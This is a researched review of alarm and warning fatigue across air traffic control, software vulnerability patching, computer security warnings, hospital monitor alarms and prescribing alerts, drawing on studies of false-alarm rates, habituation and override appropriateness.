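Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar records around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. They worked out whether each alert was true or false, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the response took and whether the aircraft ended up too close together. Although 47% of the alerts were false, there appeared to be no cry-wolf effect. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true one or respond to it late, and their aircraft were no more likely to come too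 close.

This result fits the decision rule better than it fits probability matching. About half of the alerts were true, looking at the radar takes seconds, and a collision could kill hundreds of people. A controller who weighed those seconds against the risk of a collision would look every time, whereas one who matched probabilities would ignore nearly half of the alerts.

The controllers also had their own view of the traffic and often acted before the alert sounded, so the alert mostly confirmed what they already knew. The study is therefore less informative about people who have only the warning to go on, such as a computer user who sees a certificate error. Five facilities are also too few for a precise comparison, and the study could have missed a weak cry-wolf effect. Still, it is good evidence that a high rate of false alarms does not automatically make skilled people stop responding.

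Other studies of conflict alerts report higher rates. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of the alerts at centres controlling aircraft en route were nuisances, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings. They based these estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded. An accurate alert can still be a nuisance if the controller has already dealt with the problem, so the 62% is not directly comparable with the 47%.

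*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), which presents the same research as the paper on shared alarm sounds, examined all 315 conflict alerts that a West African system produced over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them to be false. One cause was a fault in how the system combined position data from different sensors. Because a real alert could mean a collision, a quick look would be worthwhile even if only one alert in 158 was real. But controllers would need unusual discipline to keep looking, and fixing the sensor data would do more good than reminding them to pay attention.

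### Software flaws and hurried patches

People who maintain computer systems now face the same decision thousands of times a year. A newly discovered security flaw in software usually gets a public record with an identifying number, called a CVE. Each record is a warning to everyone who runs that software, and heeding it normally means installing a patch, an update that fixes the flaw.

The number of security flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the 2025 total, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI tools. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, and that share has stayed stable.

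The predictive value depends on whose list of exploited flaws one uses. VulnCheck added 1,363 to its list during the year. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), citing the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that only around 200 of some 95,000 flaws (about 1 in 475) had reached the list kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Both figures will probably rise, because attackers have not had time to exploit the newest flaws. The share is lower for any one organisation, because it doesn't run most of the affected software.

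Security flaws found by AI tools are no safer to ignore than other flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

If attackers exploit a stable share of a growing number of flaws, the number they exploit grows too. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported a forecast that patching work would stay flat for teams that focused on flaws attackers were using or would probably use soon. Since then, the number of flaws has far exceeded the forecast. VulnCheck counted nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, and more than 850 followed in the next four and a half months.

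Patches can do damage, so installing every one immediately is thorough but risky. In one week of November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). The US director of national intelligence said that the NSA's systems did "not come back up" as expected after urgent patching (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but it didn't say what the fix was for. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked.

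*Patching in the AI age* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that experts and officials think hurried patching probably contributed to the recent disruptions, although the causes remain unclear. Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at a security company, said that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on.

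The decision rule can account for this by counting the expected damage from the patch as part of the cost of heeding the warning. Suppose that a company would lose 1,000 hours of work to a break-in, and that if attackers exploit a flaw at all, they have a 10% chance of reaching this company. If the flaw has a 1.4% chance of being exploited, the patch saves 1.4 hours on average. Installing it takes half an hour, and a rushed installation has a 1% chance of causing an outage that loses 200 hours, so the expected total is 2.5 hours. The company would do better to wait and test the patch. But if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the expected saving rises to 100 hours, and the company should install the patch immediately. These numbers are invented, but they show why one policy for all patches works badly.

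The US government has moved in this direction. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off low-risk ones. Agencies must consider whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. The first three factors mainly affect the chance of harm, and the last affects its size. Agencies previously had to rank flaws by a severity score, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. That score describes the flaw itself, so it doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether an agency's own systems are exposed.

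The change could save a lot of work. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of the flaws needed fixing within three days, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Ranking may not be enough, though. The same article reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of exploited ones, down from 38% the year before, even though those warnings have the strongest evidence behind them. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline.

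The volunteers and small teams who write free software have a related problem, because AI has made reports of flaws easy to produce while checking them still takes a person's time. Clubic reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, stopped offering rewards for reported flaws in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team. Since late October, the team has handled only serious and critical flaws in private, and anyone who finds a lesser one has to post it publicly.

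A decision to wait also needs reviewing, because the risk can rise after a patch comes out. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), Google's researchers suggest that most of the year's growth in exploitation came from attackers quickly targeting flaws that were already public, possibly with the help of AI tools that analyse patches. According to VulnCheck, the median delay between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

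## How repetition reduces attention to warnings

Habituation can lead people to dismiss a familiar warning without considering whether it is worth the time to check, even if they would want to heed it if they stopped to think.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) sets out a theory of how habituation works. When somebody first sees a warning, the brain forms a mental model of it and automatically compares later warnings with that model. If a later warning is similar, the person relies on memory and pays less attention to the screen, but attention returns if something has changed. The memory also fades with time, so a person who hasn't seen the warning for a while should notice it more.

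### How habituation differs from a decision

A user who has decided that a warning is probably false may click as quickly as one who hasn't taken it in, but the two explanations predict different behaviour when something changes.

| What changes | If people ignore the warning by choice | If people have habituated to it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning looks different but means the same | They still ignore it | They notice it again, at least for a while |
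| The danger becomes more serious | They heed it more, if they know about the change | They respond much as before, because they don't take in the new information |
| They have a rest from the warning | They still ignore it | They partly recover their attention |

These predictions aren't conclusive. A person might reasonably take a new design as a sign of a new danger, or forget during a rest how often the warning had been wrong. Paying less attention also doesn't always lead to a worse response, because someone can recognise a familiar warning at a glance and still respond correctly. For example, when programmers block fewer of an AI agent's commands late in a long session, we can't tell why from the count alone.

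### Brain scans and eye tracking

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure how the brain responds to repeated security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply after the second viewing and kept falling. The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance, and found that people habituated to it substantially less.

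Vance and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, extended the measurements to five consecutive days. Each day, 15 people aged 19 to 29 lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images for three seconds each; 160 showed security warnings and the rest showed ordinary software. Each warning appeared four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others appeared once with a symbol, once on a red background, once with a jiggling animation and once zooming in. Participants rated how serious each warning was. Some of the software images were new each day, which helped the researchers separate habituation from tiredness.

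An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The average fell from 9.1 per viewing on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, the count fell by about a quarter of a fixation with each repetition, or about 0.76 by the fourth viewing. Overnight, people regained about half of that loss (0.37). The brain scans also showed a partial recovery between days.

Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in attention but did not stop it. Eye fixations on the changing warnings fell about a third more slowly than on the unchanging ones within a day, and about a fifth more slowly over the five days.

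Attention declined more slowly for the warnings that changed in appearance, which suggests that the repeated appearance mattered. This difference is hard to explain as people just saving effort once they had rated a warning, because the changing warnings had the same text each time and participants had no more reason to reread them than the unchanging ones. The experiment couldn't show whether people who look less at a warning are also less likely to obey it.

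### Three weeks of phone warnings

Vance and colleagues recruited 134 students and analysed data from the 102 who took part for at least seven days. They asked the students to visit an app store on their own Android phones on each of 15 weekdays, install three of the ten apps on offer and rank them. The researchers had built the store but told the students that they had no connection with it.

Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Many were harmless, such as changing the phone's wallpaper. But about a third of the warnings included a risky permission: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time or selling the user's browsing data. The instructions were to reject any app that requested one of these, and the students had to pass a quiz on them before starting. They could also lose their course credit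 if they reviewed too many risky apps.

For 55 of the students, the warning always had the same design, although the permissions on it varied. For the other 47, the design changed each time. The researchers made 16 versions, half of them animated, and switched to a different set of four every four days.

Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, the group with the fixed design rejected 55% and the group with the changing design rejected 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so people can start to miss warnings even when they see few of them. Students were more likely to reject a risky app after a break of a day or more, although this result was of borderline statistical significance.

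At the end of the study, the researchers asked the students how much each permission concerned them. On a scale from 1 to 7, average concern was 6.0 for the risky permissions and 2.0 for the safe ones. The students as a group were still concerned about the risky permissions even though they had increasingly accepted them, so it is unlikely that they had simply decided the permissions were acceptable.

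The students might have decided that the warnings were empty, because nobody came to any harm from installing a risky app. Part of the decline could therefore be a cry-wolf effect. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the lack of harm was equally true of both groups. A cry-wolf effect therefore doesn't easily explain the 21-point gap between them, but it could explain some of the 11-point fall in the group with changing warnings, as could boredom with the task. Android doesn't really use these four permissions, and the students' average age was 22, so the exact percentages may not apply to other warnings or other people.

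### When harmless notices train people to ignore serious ones

Habituation to one signal can carry over to another that resembles it, which psychologists call generalisation. If a serious warning looks like the notices people dismiss all day, they may dismiss it the first time they see it. Vance and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of 40,191 Android users, who received nearly 26 notifications a day on average. A security warning in the same style would have resembled thousands of notifications they had already seen.

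In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were less likely to consent when the dialog asked politely or when its buttons suggested that the choice was voluntary. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily they accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that people had become used to dialogs that leave them no real choice, presumably because licence agreements are everywhere, and so accepted this one blindly.

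The sample is large, but the explanation is partly a guess. A button that suggests a voluntary choice also shows users that they can refuse, and some may have refused for that reason rather than because the design was unfamiliar. A more direct sign of generalisation comes from a 2009 laboratory study by Sunshine and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise. People remembered how they had responded to earlier security warnings and responded the same way to new ones, even when the level of risk had changed.

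Because of this generalisation, when a company adds another unnecessary pop-up to its website, visitors also become a little more likely to dismiss warnings from other sources, although the company itself may lose nothing.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

Some computer warnings remain useful despite repetition. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25.4 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during normal browsing, mostly in May and June 2013. The table shows how often people clicked through, meaning they continued to the website despite the warning.

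| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (harmful software) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Earlier laboratory studies had made browser warnings look much less effective. In two of them, 55% to 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox certificate warning similar to the 2013 one. But in one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

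People mostly heeded malware and phishing warnings, almost all of which were correct, and were more willing to ignore certificate warnings, many of which were false alarms. This fits quite well with the idea that people decide whether to heed a warning.

Habituation may also have played a part. In Chrome, the most common certificate error made up 56% of the total, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through them only 57% of the time. About half of users had clicked through the common error within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with warning fatigue. But they note that regular users of a website with the common error see it on every visit and so expect it, whereas an expired certificate appears on a site that used to work normally and may surprise them.

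The gap between the browsers is hard to interpret because they didn't show warnings in the same situations. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a website's certificate, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. If someone met two websites with faulty certificates, left the first and visited the second nine times, the click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behaviour. Chrome also gave users no way to proceed to some important websites when their certificates failed, which removed warnings that people would have been likely to heed. Akhawe and Felt estimated that this blocking could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. The wording and pictures probably mattered too, but these figures don't show how much.

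### Browser warnings since 2013

The 2013 percentages describe designs that browser makers have since replaced. By 2018, redesigned warnings had raised the share of people who heeded them, according to *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018). Malkin and Egelman surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users when a real warning appeared. They thought the share could still be higher, and noted earlier evidence that many people did not understand the warnings.

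The biggest recent change concerns websites that don't use HTTPS, which encrypts web connections. Without it, an attacker on the network can read or alter what passes between the user and the site. Chrome used to put a "Not Secure" label in the address bar, but users could easily overlook it, and it appeared only after the connection had exposed their data. In October 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Chrome now asks all users for permission before making such a connection.

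Google had planned the change to limit repeated warnings. A warning on every insecure connection would interrupt users about once in every 50 page visits, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Chrome therefore doesn't repeat the warning for a site that the user visits regularly. It also doesn't warn about private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, because certificates for them are hard to get and an attacker would have to be on the same local network.

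As a result, few people see the warning often. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of desktop users don't see one in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. Phone users see them even less often. These figures show that Google has kept the number of warnings down, but they don't measure how many people heed them, so they can't be compared with the click-through rates from 2013.

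### Which remedies last

Varying a warning's appearance has the best experimental support, but the effect slowly wears off. In the phone experiment, adherence was still falling in the group with changing designs, and nobody knows what would have happened after six months. People might become as used to sixteen designs as to one. Constant changes could also make genuine warnings harder to recognise and easier to fake. It would make sense to save the most distinctive designs for the most serious dangers, so that those warnings don't resemble everyday notices.

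A break from the warning also restores some attention. In the eye-tracking data, this overnight recovery shrank over the week, but neither the brain scans nor the phone experiment confirmed that.

Clearer information about the consequences can help people who read it. Chrome's certificate warning described the specific error in its main text, and click-through rates varied a lot between errors. Firefox gave these details only under a "Technical Details" link, which nobody in the sample clicked, and in a final dialog, where users confirmed at similar rates for every error. Important information therefore belongs in the main warning. But clarity doesn't prevent habituation. The students in the phone study had passed a quiz on which permissions to reject, and those with the fixed design still ended up accepting 45% of the risky apps.

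Requiring an extra click may not stop people from dismissing a warning. Chrome users needed two clicks to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox users needed one, yet Chrome users got past them more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that once people decide to proceed, they click as many times as necessary, although a much greater obstacle might still deter them.

A forced delay, which keeps the button inactive for a few seconds, gives people time to read the warning. The browser figures don't show whether this works, and people may just look away until the button becomes active. The delay is also just as long for false warnings as for real ones. If only one warning in 54 is real, a five-second delay adds up to four and a half minutes of waiting for each real danger. That wait is worthwhile to protect a company's database, but too long if the danger is a few minutes of rework.

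Showing fewer warnings is the remedy most likely to last, because it reduces the repetition that causes habituation. Chrome could do this only because most websites had already adopted HTTPS. According to Thompson and colleagues, secure connections made up about 30–45% of page visits in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. If Google had introduced the same warning in 2015, many users would have seen it constantly.

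Because Chrome limits repeated warnings, it does not warn users again if an attacker later targets an insecure site that they have already approved and still visit at least every two weeks.

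## Hospital alarms and prescribing alerts

Hospitals can't easily make their warnings as rare as Chrome's, because their patients are ill and many of the drugs they use are dangerous. Hospital staff deal with two main kinds of warning. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a reading such as heart rate crosses a limit, or when the heart's rhythm looks abnormal. Prescribing software shows an alert when somebody orders an unusual dose, or a drug that may interact badly with the patient's other drugs or trigger a recorded allergy. Everyone within earshot hears a monitor alarm, and it may stop by itself. A prescribing alert appears to one person at a computer, who often has to respond before completing the order.

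### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors of the 461 patients treated there produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Those audible alarms averaged 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes. If a nurse spent 30 seconds on each, one patient's alarms would take more than an hour and a half a day.

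Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 audible alarms for abnormal heart rhythms against the recorded traces. They judged 88.8% of them false.

| Alarm | What it should mean | Number checked | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole | No heartbeat for five or six seconds | 792 | 67.0% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | The heart is quivering instead of pumping | 158 | 32.3% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | A fast run of beats starting in the lower chambers | 3,861 | 86.8% |
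| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | A similar run at a normal speed | 4,361 | 94.8% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for three seconds | 2,239 | 87.7% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Slow beats starting in the lower chambers | 1,260 | 96.7% |

One patient, whose heartbeat produced a weak signal in several of the monitor's leads, accounted for 45% of these alarms, so the overall figure depends heavily on one person. But the problem was wider, since 183 people had at least one ventricular tachycardia alarm.

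Even a true alarm often required no treatment. The guidelines that Drew and colleagues used recommend treating ventricular tachycardia in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, 12 episodes lasted that long, about one for every 300 ventricular tachycardia alarms. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

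Drew and colleagues also describe a death at another American hospital that the press reported in 2010. The patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Why monitors sound so often

Some of the San Francisco alarms came from settings that didn't suit the patient. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and an average heart rate of 130 to 135. The hospital's upper limit was 130. Over six days, the monitor produced 15,433 alarms for the high heart rate and another 15,296 for the atrial fibrillation, which the staff already knew about. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and made the atrial fibrillation alarm silent, but nobody did.

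The hospital had made this more likely by choosing more cautious defaults than the manufacturer's. The factory limit for heart rate was 150, and the factory setting for atrial fibrillation was a silent message. The hospital had also made the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm audible, although the rhythm needs no treatment. After the study, the hospital silenced that alarm again, which it expected to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

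The anaesthetists in Cook and Woods's study worked hard to reconfigure their monitor, but these nurses often left theirs unchanged. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on, and without it the monitor could misclassify paced beats as a dangerous rhythm. Drew and colleagues suggest that the monitor should detect repeated alarms and offer the nurse a new limit. This would make tailoring much quicker, but a nurse tired of the noise might accept an unsafe limit.

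Only 9% of the false rhythm alarms came with a poor signal, although problems such as loose electrodes and patient movement set off 791,632 technical alarms, most of them silent. Many of the false rhythm alarms seemed to come from a brief movement during an otherwise clear recording. Brushing one's teeth, for example, can look like a dangerous rhythm in six of the seven available leads while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. The software didn't make full use of all seven leads. In 91% of the false asystole alarms that the researchers checked for this, at least one lead showed a heartbeat.

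Newer equipment, such as wearable monitors, has not solved the problem. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found 48 studies that examined alerts. Alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 of them, and staff in some hospitals had deliberately disabled alarms.

### Making every audible alarm require action

*Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*, from ECRI, a non-profit that evaluates medical technology, describes how Boston Medical Center cut audible alarms on a general cardiology unit by 89% in a six-week trial without buying equipment. Before the trial, the unit's heart-rate alarms were low-level warnings that stopped when the reading returned to normal. Nurses were reluctant to leave another patient for an alarm that probably meant nothing, and they expected that it would stop by itself or that a less busy colleague would respond. Because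 nobody dealt with the cause, the same alarm kept coming back.

The hospital decided that staff should act immediately on any alarm they could hear. It turned some warnings into silent messages and raised the heart-rate warnings to the highest level, "crisis". A nurse who heard one had to look at the patient and then either respond to a real problem or, with a second nurse's agreement, adjust the limits to suit that patient. The hospital also widened the default heart-rate limits from 50–120 beats a minute to 45–130 and had staff replace the electrodes every day.

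In this trial, making alarms more urgent gave nurses a reason to correct the setting behind a repeated alarm. They had little reason to do so when the alarm would stop without them. The hospital made all the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%*, the unit's weekly alarm count fell from 87,823 to 9,967, and the hospital attributed no adverse events to the changes. This is limited evidence of safety, because even if the new settings caused an average of one missed emergency a year on the unit, there would be about an 89% chance of seeing none in six weeks. Nurses said they had more time for patients and felt less drained, and patients' satisfaction scores rose. The hospital extended the changes to its nine other units with this kind of monitoring.

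### How often prescribers override alerts

Prescribers override most drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined the results of earlier studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

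One reason doctors override alerts is that the software applies general rules with little information about the situation. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, doctors who switched a patient from one blood thinner to another got an interaction alert because the software still counted the drug they were stopping. Doctors there also overrode 99 allergy alerts for acetaminophen (paracetamol), only 10 of which were for patients with a recorded allergy to acetaminophen alone. The other patients had a recorded allergy to a combination, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, so the other ingredient may have caused the reaction.

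Some alerts also appear at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that told doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines. It appeared if they opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it, when they could not usefully respond to the alert.

Few of the alerts that doctors commonly override seem to matter. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022), reviewers examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose those drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share of relevant alerts is probably higher in general.

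An override doesn't always mean the doctor ignored the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times, and in 283 of those cases they chose as their reason that they would measure the blood pressure again. Measuring again is a sensible response to a single high reading, if the doctors did it.

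### How many overrides were right

Nanji and colleagues examined three years of alerts at a large teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely by alert type.

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
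| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Substitute from the hospital's preferred list | 82.5% |
| Substitute because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Substitute because of poor kidney function | 2.2% |

Most duplicate-drug alerts were therefore a waste of time. Nearly everyone who overrode a kidney alert should have heeded it. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary of the study, reports that clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in all and cautions that the results may not apply to commercial systems because the hospital had built its own software.

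Whether clinicians have good reason to trust an alert can depend on their hospital's software. Brigham and Women's Hospital had tailored the alerts in its own system to be as specific as possible. It lost this tailoring when it moved to a commercial system in 2015, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Researchers then studied 2,448 overrides in its intensive care units in 2016 and 2017. About half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned salts such as potassium, which the old system had never flagged. The reviewers considered these alerts insignificant and most of the overrides appropriate.

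The reviewers judged 81.6% of the 2,448 overrides appropriate. Almost two-thirds of the sample involved alerts about drug combinations that can disturb the heart's rhythm, so the percentage is weak evidence about other kinds of alert.

The study's data on patient harm are more useful. When staff gave the drug after an override, reviewers looked for harm from it without knowing whether the override had been judged appropriate. They found definite or possible harm after 16.5 in every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 in every 100 appropriate ones. The gap suggests that the overrides judged inappropriate were more dangerous. But 52 of the 56 harms were only possible, meaning that something else, such as the illness itself, could have caused them. One of these patients died after a cardiac arrest.

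Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so an average would mean very little. Only five of the 44 studies measured patient outcomes.

### Workload or repetition

Clinicians may override alerts because they are too busy to consider them, or because they have seen them too often. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations with records from 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

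The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference to how often they accepted reminders. But their acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A repeat was a reminder that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. The chance of a clinician overriding a repeat was 88% if they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it.

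This doesn't prove that repetition causes overrides. A reminder about a vaccination may keep returning until somebody gives the vaccine, so accepting fewer reminders could cause more repeats. The measure of workload was also crude, because a clinician with few visits in a year may work part-time and still be rushed all day. The results for drug alerts were in the same direction but weaker. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those alerts, so repetition could hardly lower the rate further.

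Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation by following six new reminders. Only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a fall, and the researchers thought that patients seen later in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. But the clinicians received thousands of reminders a year, so they may already have been used to the format. In an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

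Some alerts keep people's attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) followed alerts about certain painkillers for patients whose genes make them slower to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 60% to 66% of the alerts each year from 2020 to 2024. There were only 2,361 alerts in those five years, and each depended on the patient's own test result. Clinicians accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, which suggests they were still weighing each case.

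### What the override rate leaves out

A hospital can reduce overrides by removing the alerts that clinicians override most. Suppose its software shows 1,000 alerts a week, 100 of them about dangerous orders. Clinicians heed 60 of those 100 and override the other 940 alerts. The table shows the effect of removing 800 of the irrelevant alerts, and of also removing 50 of the important ones by mistake, including 30 that clinicians would have heeded.

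| | Alerts | Overrides | Override rate | Dangerous orders that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 940 | 94% | 40 |
| 800 irrelevant alerts removed | 200 | 140 | 70% | 40 |
| 50 important alerts removed as well | 150 | 120 | 80% | 70 |

The first change saves a lot of time but makes patients safer only if clinicians pay more attention to the remaining alerts. Ancker and colleagues' results give some reason to hope they will. The second change makes patients less safe, even though the override rate is still well below its initial level.

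A hospital can also lower the rate by making alerts harder to override. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital with three levels of alert. The system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 1.0% of those that triggered a reminder. The levels covered different problems, so the force of the alert doesn't explain the whole difference. But when a mandatory alert is wrong, it can delay a drug the patient needs.

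Researchers have mostly counted alerts and overrides. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that ten reported override rates but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. They propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, after allowing for other causes. A correct override would then count as an appropriate response. Somebody would have to judge each response, which takes far more work than counting clicks, and nobody has yet validated the measure.

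### Reviewing alerts one at a time

*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a programme in which Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee asked its clinicians to find out which alerts were worth keeping. The hospital had 419 alerts in use, which appeared 488,425 times a week. About 9% of these interrupted the user.

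The organisers ranked the alerts by burden, which was the number of times an alert appeared plus ten times the number of times it interrupted users and they overrode it. The flu vaccination alerts appeared 39,740 times and had 6,681 such overrides, for a score of 106,550. Each participant then chose an alert and worked through ten steps, which included reading the comments people had left when overriding it, contacting those who received it most, and reviewing the medical evidence. Participants had to consider whether the alert should exist before they tried to improve it, and they tested any change before release.

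After two three-month rounds, participants had reviewed 84 alerts, and alerts were appearing over 70,000 fewer times a week, a drop of 15.4%. This reduction was much smaller than Boston's, but the reviewers had examined only a fifth of the alerts, and the aim was also to correct faulty ones and add useful new ones. The evaluation covered the changes and the number of alerts, so it doesn't show whether patients were safer.

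### Filtering alerts with machine learning

Reviewing alerts by hand is slow, and a rule that is right for one patient may be wrong for the next. Several companies and hospitals have therefore tried machine learning, in which software learns from past records which prescriptions look risky. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes its use at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. A commercial system called MedAware generated nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based software. Its alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes to prescriptions.

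These results are impressive if the new system led to eight times as many prescription changes in total. They are harder to judge if the last two figures are rates per alert, because the new system would then have shown about 5% as many relevant alerts as the old one and led doctors to change about 8% as many prescriptions. Some of the missing alerts may have been repeats or minor problems, but others may have been worth seeing.

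MedAware can also find problems that rules miss. In a study at two Boston medical centres, it generated 10,668 alerts, 68.2% of which the existing software would not have produced. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample clinically valid. A hospital that adds such a system without removing old alerts would therefore give its doctors more alerts to read, although the new ones would be better.

These are comparisons between systems, not randomised trials that follow patients. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested another machine-learning system, MedGuard, in outpatient care, but had no comparison group.

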